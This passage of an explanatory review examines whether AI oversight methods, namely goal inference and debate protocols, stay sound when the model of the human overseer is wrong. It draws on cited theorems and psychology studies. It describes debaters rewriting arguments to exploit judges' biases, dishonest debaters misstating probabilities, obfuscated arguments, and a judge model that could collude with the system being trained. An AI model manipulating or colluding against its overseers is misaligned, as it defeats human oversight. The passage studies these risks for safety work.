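Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the proof starts with a data set and then constructs a human to fit it. Their positive result averages over data that the human actually produces. It assumes that the policies are *strongly log-concave* in the goal θ, meaning that the log-probability of each choice, as a function of θ, has downward curvature of at least a constant *c*. The expected squared error is then at most 2/*c* times the average KL divergence between the human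 and the model.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. Under the learner's wrong model, the true goal's average log-loss exceeds the lowest achievable by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred goal's log-loss cannot be below the lowest achievable, so it is lower than the true goal's by at most the KL divergence. By log-concavity, a goal at distance *d* from the inferred goal, which fits the data best, has a log-loss at least *cd*²/2 higher. For the true goal, *d*² is therefore at most 2/*c* times the divergence. This version requires log-concavity only of the assumed model, which a designer can check.

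The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the error itself by only a factor of ten. The bound can also be loose. Suppose approving a routine invoice is worth 4.6 units more to the overseer than refusing it. With β = 1, the model predicts that she approves 99% of such invoices. If lapses of attention reduce this to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.144, as in the first section, and the learner infers a value of 2.2, an error of 2.4. If values up to 4.6 are possible, *c* is 0.0099, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is below 5.4.

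Log-concavity can fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone move up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of goals.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In simulations of people who underestimated how often their moves went astray, cared too little about the future or were still learning the task, the error in the inferred goal grew smoothly with the error in the model of the person. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy. However, the "true human" in this test was a policy trained on pooled data from all ten players,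 the assumed models were made by mixing that policy directly with near-optimal play, and the goal was a single number. The test shows that errors in inference can grow gradually as the model gets worse, but not that they would for a rich set of goals.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for most pairs.

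For Boltzmann-rational models, Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for the error in the inferred reward function to stay below a chosen level. The human must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward function. An overseer who gives late fees 5% too much weight, but is otherwise Boltzmann-rational, would satisfy this condition. But a guarantee that covered every small departure from the model would require that very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour, and Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model has this property.

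This is because someone who slightly prefers supplier A and someone who slightly prefers supplier B will behave almost identically, although their preferences are opposite. Little is at stake in such cases on the scale fixed by β, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. It matters more if β is unknown, because a person who chooses almost at random may be indifferent or may care a great deal and choose badly.

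Their results about wrong parameters are harder to dismiss. An error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Suppose two reward functions are the same, except that the second adds 90 to one step and subtracts 100 from the step that always follows. For a person with a discount factor of 0.9, who values the next step at 0.9 times the present one, the changes cancel, and both functions lead to the same behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.95, they leave a net loss of 5. Multiplying the changes by a thousand makes the loss 5,000, but the person with a factor of 0.9 still behaves the same under both functions.

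The same problem arises if the learner is wrong about how the person thinks the world works. In another of their examples, two reward functions lead to identical behaviour on a slippery grid, where moves often go diagonally, but on a grid where moves are exact, one rewards going right and the other going left. By contrast, errors in β never change the inferred ranking of policies, which agrees with Milli and colleagues' result for best-fitting weights.

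The two papers differ mainly in which goals they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one best-fitting goal, and their experiments infer one number inside a reward function of known form. The learner cannot add 90 to the reward for one step and subtract 100 from the next, so an error in the discount factor can do little harm. Skalse and Abate allow all reward functions and consider the worst case, where any difference that the behaviour does not reveal can mislead the learner. They also criticise using ordinary distance between parameters, since two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite ways.

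Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor causes a proportionally small KL divergence, but the constant of proportionality is large. In their grid worlds, with five actions, a reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500. That is too high to be useful in practice, so the reassurance comes from their experiments.

Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, and Hong and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward function. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the robots that overrode people they should have obeyed were those with too few features to represent that function.

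## Guarantees that rely on a human judge

Inferring a person's goals from her choices requires a theory of how the two are related. Debate, a training method, does not need one. Two AI systems argue about a question too big for a person to check, a human judge settles one small point on which they disagree, and the training process rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The theorems about debate treat the judge as an *oracle*, a device that answers any question in a single step and whose inner workings are unknown. They include no set of goals or class of policies for her.

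### Checking one step out of thousands

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, write the human oracle as a function O from questions to yes-or-no answers. A task is a procedure of T steps, some of which query the oracle. They define the correct result as the procedure's output when the human answers every query.

Suppose the payments office wants to know whether all 4,000 invoices from one supplier are in order. The procedure compares each invoice with the delivery records and, where they differ, asks the overseer whether the supplier's explanation is acceptable. Doing all of this herself would take her weeks. In a debate, it takes three stages:

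1. One AI system, the defender, carries out the whole procedure and writes down every step. Where the procedure would ask the overseer something, the defender predicts her answer.
2. The other system, the critic, names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking the overseer if the step depends on her judgement. The result decides the debate.

If the defender's conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest critic can name it. If every step is right, the critic has no error to name. The honest debater therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs to do little more work than the procedure requires. The human answers the same number of questions however long the procedure is.

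This version needs *cross-examination*, the questioning of separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers. Without cross-examination, the defender can state where the procedure stood at its halfway point, and the critic picks which half to dispute. Repeating this for 20 rounds narrows a million steps to one.

The theorem guarantees that the verdict matches the one the overseer would have reached by going through all 4,000 invoices. If she would accept a forged delivery note, accepting it counts as correct.

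A realizability assumption also remains. The human can be any function, but both debaters have access to that function. In practice, the AI systems must predict her answers, and an honest defender who mispredicts one can lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the systems' ability, and they leave open whether an approximately correct copy of the function would be enough.

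### Judges who answer at random

People do not always answer the same question the same way, so the paper's main theorem allows a random oracle. Each question has a fixed probability of getting a "yes", and every answer is an independent draw.

Randomness gives a dishonest defender a new strategy, which is to misstate every probability by an amount too small to notice. Over thousands of steps, these errors could change the result. The theorem therefore requires the procedure to be stable in a sense called *K-Lipschitz*. For any other oracle O′,

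|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question),

where the left side refers to the procedure's final output. A procedure that approves the supplier only if the overseer accepts all 4,000 invoices is very unstable. If her probability of accepting each one falls from 100% to 99.9%, the supplier's chance of approval falls from 100% to 1.8%, so K must be above 980. A procedure that examines one invoice at random has a K of about 1.

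In this version, the defender states a probability for each step, and the two debaters jointly generate a random number that determines the outcome, so neither controls it. The critic may challenge any step, and the judge then collects many answers to the question at that step and compares the share of "yes" answers with the defender's probability. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate can raise this rate, and if the repeats are independent, the majority result of 101 debates is wrong at most about 2% of the time.

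The number of human answers needed grows with the square of K, not with the length of the procedure, but it is still large. With K = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million answers to a single question to detect an error of about 0.17 percentage points. The paper also checks the theorem in the proof language Lean, using somewhat different constants.

Honesty here means correctly predicting what human raters would say, as an example in the paper shows. A researcher asks an AI system to review studies on caffeine and learning and to leave out any with clear methodological flaws. The defender excludes one study and predicts that 75% of human raters would find it flawed. If the critic objects, raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 75%. If the study had a subtle flaw that 90% of raters would miss, the defender would win by predicting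 10%, even though the study is flawed.

### Prover–estimator debate

The defender in the 2023 protocol has to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. Recursive debates avoid this by splitting a claim into subclaims and pursuing only one, but they are vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a debater might falsely claim that a large number is prime and split the claim into "no factor in this range", "no factor in the next range" and so on. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number has a factor, but finding that factor may be practically impossible, so the honest critic cannot tell which subclaim is false.

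*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's job from locating a flaw to estimating probabilities. The *prover* splits the claim into subclaims, and the critic, now called the *estimator*, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. In each round, the prover earns reward if the previous estimate differs from the new ones in the direction the prover said. The human answers only in the last round, where that answer replaces the estimates.

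The premise about the human differs from the 2023 paper's in two ways. First, the oracle is deterministic again, so the human always gives the same answer to the same question. Second, only the prover has to know the correct answers, including those the human would give. The estimator just needs probabilities that the prover cannot tell apart from the truth.

In exchange, the argument has to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. Suppose a conclusion follows the majority of many studies, and two-thirds of them support it. Overturning it would take errors about a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, a single error is enough and ρ is 50. If all 4,000 invoices have to be in order, ρ is 4,000.

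An honest prover needs a stable argument to win, but an honest estimator can beat a false argument on average whether or not that argument is stable. When arguments are unstable, the protocol therefore tends to reject true claims rather than accept false ones. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which has since been corrected.

The guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions. In any approximate equilibrium of the training game, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that the assumption that the prover knows the human's answers and the stability condition each fail on at most a share ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels, each can fail on at most about one question in 410,000.

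### Random and systematic error

All these theorems treat the human's answers, or the long-run frequencies of those answers, as the truth. Whether this assumption is harmless depends on what kinds of mistakes people make.

| How the judges err | One judge is wrong | The majority is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each independently, 10% of the time | 10% | 0.03% |
| All on the same 10% of questions | 10% | 10% |
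| All on the same 5%, and each independently on 5% of the rest | 9.75% | 5% |
| Independently, on a question that 60% of people get wrong | 60% | 75% |

Majority voting can remove most random error with few judges. Applying the stability condition at each of five levels with ρ = 4 multiplies the judges' error probability by at most 1,024. To keep the conclusion's error probability below 5%, each answer must be wrong less than about 0.005% of the time. A majority vote of 15 judges achieves this if each judge errs independently 10% of the time. Adding votes does not remove an error that every judge shares, and voting makes the result worse where most people are wrong.

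Shared error is a particular concern if AI systems replace the human judge, as they would in most plans for large-scale training. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries of copies of one language model. For one family of models, jurors' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. At 0.95, averaging 11 votes reduces noise no more than 1.05 independent votes would. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

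Human judges share errors too, and debaters can cause them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. One AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, length or fallacies. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift occurred whether that side was right or wrong.

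The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a debater to win selects for persuasive speeches in much the same way. If a case would otherwise split judges evenly and manipulation raises the manipulator's share to 58.6%, a majority of 101 independent judges will side with the manipulator about 96% of the time. These judges' answers depended on how a debater put the case, which also undermines the idea of an oracle as a function of the question alone.

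*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports a larger study that tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer, did not help. When the researchers combined individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

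Debate clearly helped, but even the weighted votes were wrong about a third of the time. Keeping only individual judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75%, but discarded 72% of the judgements. Neither experiment tests the theorems directly, because the participants judged whole debates, while a theorem's oracle answers one narrow question. People may be much more accurate on narrow questions, but the theorems require them to be far more accurate than they were in these experiments.

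### The premise in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explicitly states its assumption about the human judge, which has two parts. It requires limits only on systematic error, on the expectation that random errors will average out during training. The first limit is on how far human judgement departs from reality, and the second is on how far a model that simulates the judge departs from the human. The second limit is an approximate form of realizability, since the training process must find a model that matches the human on the questions debates produce.

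For the first limit, they propose trial debates and comparisons with known answers in fields such as mathematics. They acknowledge that results in mathematics may not carry over to questions nobody can verify, that people may have unidentified biases, and that it is unclear how much systematic error is acceptable. For the second limit, the main danger is a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

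Even a perfect oracle may not be enough if it sees only the smallest subclaims, because a debater could use the same word in different senses. For example, one subclaim might be that every "verified" supplier is safe to pay, where "verified" means that someone phoned the bank. Another might be that a particular supplier is "verified", meaning that its tax number is valid. The oracle could correctly accept each subclaim in its own sense, but it would not follow that this supplier is safe to pay.

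### Letting the critic overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a debate protocol that tolerates some systematic human error. Asking the same question again can average out noise, but if people are reliably wrong about a question, the protocol has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

Irving proposes assuming that the human is wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. The critic may choose a rule that marks up to a share ε of questions and replace the human's answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every such set of replacements. That argument also survives the human's actual errors if they stay within the limit.

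A rule that covers every possible question is too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic early in the debate and asking it, from the same saved state each time, whether to reject an answer. Sampling questions from μ shows whether the copy rejects too many answers. But the copy must have worked out in advance which answers to reject, which could be very hard, and it is unclear how well the method works for debaters with limited computing power.

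The choice of μ is a more basic problem, because trained debaters may steer towards the questions people get wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that the error rate on those questions is low.

A commenter on the post objected that the critic may have too much power over any particular claim. If one supplier accounts for 0.5% of all questions and ε is 1%, the critic can replace every answer about that supplier, and the defender can prove nothing that depends on those answers. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The replies contain two suggestions. One is to pay teams of experts for more careful answers, where possible. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest ε that still allows useful progress, which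 may be smaller than the share of questions people get wrong.

### Replacing the infallible oracle

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, distinguish whether a claim is true from whether the human accepts it. A person reviews a single AI system's claim through a series of small checks, accepting it after enough passes and rejecting it at the first failure. Anyone applying the theorem must supply two limits: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. The first limit must hold however the system steers the conversation. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, including passes caused by the person's mistakes. Requiring seven passes then limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 0.8%. But if the person carries out each check on a true claim correctly 98% of the time,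 and the system always responds adequately, the claim passes all seven only 87% of the time.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also use a single AI system and keep the oracle, but they require the procedure to be *robust*, meaning that its result must not change if up to a share ε of the answers change. In their simplest protocol, the judge then needs only about 1/ε questions, ignoring smaller factors. Robustness also means that an overseer can be wrong on less than that share of the procedure's questions without changing the result, wherever her errors fall. Chen and colleagues suggest making procedures robust by rephrasing questions or taking majority votes. Rephrasing helps only if the new wording avoids the error, and votes help only with errors that people don't share, as the table above shows.

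In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) improve on prover–estimator debate by letting the critic either show that an argument is too unstable or pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities chosen to expose a lie. At each level, the critic picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, which gives at least one in 1,024 over five levels with ρ = 4. Honesty is then the best strategy on every question, not just on average, and a few thousand repetitions make the critic very likely to catch a lie. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can need substantially fewer queries than theirs, so further progress requires some assumption about the structure of that judgement.

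Chen and colleagues study one such assumption, that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and describe it as a first step towards oracles that a simple class of machine-learning models could learn. The judge then needs only one query, but the known-class premise returns because the human's answers must come from a specified set of functions. Any finite table of yes-or-no answers can be extended to such a polynomial, but the single query may then be for its value at a point that corresponds to no real question. A database could compute that value, but a person could not.

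## How well human decisions fit any known model

The theorems described so far assume that the human fits a model, and most of the experiments on their algorithms used a simulated human built to fit it. Psychologists and economists have spent decades testing how well real people fit such models. Each kind of misfit violates a different premise, so their results don't settle whether realizability holds in general.

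| How the overseer departs from the model | Premise this breaks | What could still describe her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the same request differently | Her policy is deterministic | A policy that gives probabilities |
| Has good days and bad days | Her policy depends only on the current request | A policy that depends on the whole history |
| Reacts to wording, or to the other options | Each option has a fixed value, and the features are complete | A class that takes wording and other options as inputs |
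| Belongs to a team whose members want different things | The team has one goal, and each question has one correct verdict | A separate model for each member |
| Changes because of the system | Her responses don't depend on who acted before | A model of how the system affects her |

### The same question, a different answer

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, asked 166 people to choose between gambles for real money. Each person saw the same 50 pairs of gambles four times. After the researchers excluded 11 people who seemed not to be paying attention, two answers from the same person to the same question matched 80.7% of the time. Keeping the questions in the same order made no difference, so the inconsistency seems to come mostly from the person rather than from the preceding questions.

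This inconsistency rules out any class of deterministic policies that depend only on the current question. If the payments overseer were this inconsistent, a learner that discards a model after one wrong prediction would have about an 88% chance of discarding every model within ten repeated requests. If each answer is an independent draw, even the best deterministic policy would be wrong on at least 11% of these choices. Cohen and colleagues' imitator is unaffected because a policy that gives probabilities can describe such a person exactly.

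Experts are only slightly more consistent. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive", and consistency was lower on pairs the examiners called difficult.

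If a mentor changes her answer to 10% of repeated questions, any deterministic policy will differ from her on at least about 5% of her answers. In the trillion-step example for Plaut and colleagues' agent, the bound was useless unless the best policy differed from the mentor on fewer than one decision in 100 million, a rate five million times lower. The researchers chose challenging prints, so a payments clerk would probably be more consistent than the fingerprint examiners, but hardly by that much.

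The retest also shows that some expert error is systematic. On the first test, these examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of the pairs that really matched. If such errors struck at random, an examiner who saw one of her own errors again should have repeated it about 9% of the time. She repeated it 30% of the time. Asking the same expert twice therefore removes less error than a theorem about independent mistakes would predict. (None of the four false matches in the study recurred, but four is too few to support a conclusion.)

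Some people give inconsistent answers on purpose. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, a review by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), describes their own experiment, in which they told participants that the same question would come up several times in a row. Still, 71% gave different answers, almost always on questions where neither option was clearly better. When participants could pay for a coin flip to decide for them, 29% did. They thought for a long time about the first repetition and hardly at all about the rest, as if carrying out a plan. If so, their answers were not independent draws. The main debate theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes independent draws when the judge collects many answers to one question. Collecting each answer from a different person would avoid this problem.

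Human decisions are also hard to model because different people judge the same case differently. Researchers measure these differences with a *noise audit*, in which several professionals judge the same case. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports an audit of an insurance company that found a median difference of 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies. Senior executives in various industries had expected about 10%. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told UBS about a study of 208 US federal judges, where the average sentence was seven years and two judges typically differed by about four years on the same case.

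*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains that Kahneman and his co-authors divide differences between judges into *level noise*, where some judges are harsher overall, and *pattern noise*, where judges react differently to particular cases. If a team of overseers shares the work, a learner can correct for level noise with one number per person, but pattern noise requires a fuller model of each person and knowledge of who is on duty. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found large differences between expert reviewers that often reflected stable differences in what they valued. Each reviewer might fit a simple model, even though no single set of values would fit them all.

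### Choices that no fixed set of values explains

A Boltzmann-rational person makes random errors, but each option's value to her stays the same. Tversky (1969) challenged this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* by showing that, under certain conditions, people predictably choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A simple rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose a payments overseer can pay only one of two invoices today. She pays the older one if the amounts differ by less than 100 dollars, and the larger one otherwise.

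| Invoice | Sum | Age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1,000 | 1 day |
| B | $940 | 5 days |
| C | $880 | 9 days |

Suppose an overseer pays invoice B before A and C before B, but A before C. Her rule is deterministic and takes one sentence to state, so a class of policies could easily include it. However, no assignment of values to the three invoices can reproduce her choices, so they violate the known-choice-rule premise but not the known-class premise.

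Psychologists still disagree about how common real intransitivity is. Tversky's main experiment used people who had chosen intransitively in a pre-test. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is lacking. They show that the data from many of the available studies are consistent with people moving between several rankings, each of them transitive. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many participants violated a weaker, probabilistic form of transitivity in a predictable way.

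The dispute over whether people's preferences are intransitive or are transitive but change over time matters less for a safety theorem than for psychology, because the Bradley–Terry formula can fail in both cases. An overseer who is equally likely to hold the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B on any given day is transitive every day. Over time, though, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, and the formula can't produce that pattern with any rewards.

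Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of a fixed-value model, reported in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks with different restrictions to predict how many people would pick each gamble. The table shows how often each network correctly predicted the more popular gamble.

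| What the model allows | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| People value money in any consistent way and choose by the Boltzmann formula | 81.4% |
| They also distort probabilities | 82.3% |
| One gamble can affect how people see the other | 84.8% |

The model in the first row, with its utility function learned from data, is close to what many theorems about inferring goals assume. Dropping that assumption improved the prediction for about one problem in 29. No utility function could have achieved this modest gain, because it came from letting the value of each gamble depend on the other gamble. Peterson and colleagues also found that the simpler theories did badly when one gamble was better than the other in every outcome. In their preferred model, people choose the worse gamble in such pairs at a fixed rate, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person would choose it less often as the difference in value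 grew.

Wording affects choices too. Kahneman and Tversky asked two groups to choose between the same two public health programmes, but described the outcomes to one group as lives saved and to the other as deaths. The cautious programme was chosen by 72% of the first group and 22% of the second.

A model can accommodate such effects only if it includes the relevant feature. Suppose the overseer approves 60% of odd-looking invoices marked "final notice" and 20% of the others, and one in ten carries the mark. A system that records only amounts and suppliers would learn that she approves 24% of odd-looking invoices, which is correct on average. If fraudsters then print "final notice" on everything, her approval rate rises to 60%. The system could learn the new rate from her later decisions, but it could not have predicted the change from its records. More data from before the change would only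 have narrowed its estimate around 24%.

### People who rate AI outputs

Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, assuming that each rating reflects a stable preference plus some noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested this assumption on two public data sets with ratings from 0 to 100. One was PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers. When someone rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

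In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. The paper reports inconsistency in 36% of similar pairs, but that figure overstates the inconsistency because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways that should have affected the score. On the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

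Ghafouri and colleagues found that this inconsistency was not random, as it would need to be to average out over many raters. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between consistency and harm scores may come from the scale, since someone who scores everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, the result counts against the bounded-error premise as safety cases use it, which is that systematic error is small and voting removes the rest.

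Raters can also disagree because they want different things. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that people weigh values such as safety differently, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that several answers to the same prompt may be acceptable. If 60% of raters always prefer a cautious answer and 40% always prefer a direct one, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled ratings gives the cautious answer a reward about 0.4 units higher, which represents a slight preference that no rater has.

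The pool of raters still fits a stochastic policy, "prefer the cautious answer with probability 0.6", as long as the mix of raters stays the same, so an imitator could copy it. A system that infers goals would be wrong about every rater. A theorem about judges would need a definition of a correct verdict. If "correct" means the majority's view, 40% of the raters are wrong on every such question, however carefully they answer.

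### Overseers who change

Human ratings can change because of fatigue and *annotator drift*, where labels shift over time, among other things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends periodic audits and calibration tasks to catch drift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that some of what looks like noise around a fixed preference is really a shift in the rater's state. Data sets usually record the prompts, the answers, the rater's choice and often the time, but not the rater's state, so an analyst would have to infer it from the rest.

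A policy that depends on the whole history can account for a hidden state, such as the overseer's mood. Suppose half of her days are bad, and on those days she refuses 30% of routine requests instead of 10%. At the start of a day, the correct probability of refusal is 20%. After one refusal it rises to 25%, because a bad day has become more likely, and after five in a row it is almost 30%. These predictions use only her past answers, so a history-based policy can give exactly the right probabilities without any record of her mood. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor can't have such moods, because her action depends only on the current input.

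Answering the system's questions can also change the overseer. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people became more consistent and relied more on simple rules of thumb as they repeated the choices, but they didn't get better at picking the gamble with the higher expected value. An overseer who answers hundreds of similar queries may become easier to predict without becoming a better judge. However, the participants never learned how their gambles turned out, and an overseer who sees the results of her decisions might improve.

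An overseer's consistency also depends on which questions the system asks. The agents in earlier sections ask when their models disagree or the situation is unfamiliar, and these are often hard cases, where people are least consistent. Suppose the overseer repeats her answer 99% of the time on easy requests and 60% of the time on hard ones, which make up a tenth of all requests. She would be about 95% consistent in a random audit, but only 60% consistent when answering a system that asks only about the hard requests.

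A system that tries to persuade the overseer can change her answers more directly. The rewritten debates in the study by Liu and colleagues changed answers without changing the underlying question. A model fitted before the overseer encounters such a system describes her behavior without its influence. A history-based policy can in principle include her reaction to everything the system says, but the learner has no data on that reaction until the system has said it.

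### What completeness measures

Since no model predicts people perfectly, economists ask how much of the *predictable* variation in behaviour a model captures. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls this share the model's *completeness*. As *Theory as data compression* (2026) sets it out, the formula is

completeness = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E*),

where E₀ is the prediction error of a simple baseline, E is the error of the best-fitting version of the model, and E* is the lowest error that any rule could achieve with the same features.

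Suppose guessing the overseer's decisions at random gives an error of 50%, a simple model gets 12%, and the best possible rule based on amounts and suppliers gets 10%. The model's completeness is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that it achieves, which is 38/40, or 95%. If the system could also hear the overseer's phone calls to suppliers, the best possible error might fall to 2%, and the same model's completeness would be only 38/48, or 79%. High completeness means that the model makes good use of its features, but those features may leave out information that would help predict the overseer's decisions.

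Completeness is closely related to realizability. If error is measured as average log-loss, E minus E* is the average KL divergence between the overseer's true probabilities, given those features, and those of the best model in the class. A completeness of 100% then means that the class contains the overseer's true probabilities or comes arbitrarily close to them.

The ordinary completeness measure scores only the best-fitting model in a class, as *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show how much weight a learner gives to the right model. The paper proposes a version that also accounts for how probability is spread over the models, which lowers the score of a theory with many badly fitting versions. A class of all computable policies could be 100% complete by the ordinary measure even if the right policy had an extremely small prior weight.

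Completeness is also an average. In the first section's example of ten frauds among 10,000 requests, a model that correctly predicts the overseer's decision on every request except the frauds is 99.8% complete if the baseline is random guessing and perfect prediction is possible.

### Centaur and its successors

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, the best-known attempt to predict people's behaviour across many tasks. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained on Psych-101, a dataset of more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people whose data had been held back from training, Centaur outperformed specialised psychological models in all but one experiment.

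Centaur's average log-loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models. In other words, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, and the specialised models about 57%. Much of the remaining error may be randomness that no model could predict, so how close Centaur is to the best possible model can't be judged from these figures alone.

Critics question what Centaur has learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an instruction always to press J. Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialised models. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of responses. The test with the false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the record showed participants pressing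 other keys, and a good model should use that to predict that they would keep ignoring the instruction. But on two of the tasks, Centaur beat the specialised models even when given only the sequence of key presses.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the suspicion on 14 smaller models trained on the same data. When they hid the content of the questions and the feedback but kept the sequence of choices, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance. The models were therefore using the content, at least when it was available.

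Their other result is more worrying for anyone who needs a model of an overseer. On familiar experiments, eight comparable models had almost the same log-loss, between 0.51 and 0.54, as if they had reached a limit. On 18 new experiments, their log-loss ranged from 0.79 to 1.03. Only three of all 14 models predicted the new experiments better than the best model with no training on human choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models reliably estimate how predictable people are only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

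Other critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition, and *Science* (2025) reported complaints that it can recall far more digits than a person and respond with superhuman speed. A theorem about imitation doesn't need an explanation of behaviour, but a model that remembers more than a person can will mispredict that person whenever they would forget something.

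In October 2026, two of Centaur's developers presented a successor called CORE, built from a few established principles of memory and learning (Binz and Schulz, 2026, *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*). CORE has about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as Centaur but predicted choices better in 47 of 62 studies. Some of this lead may be due to its training data, which came from a newer and larger collection.

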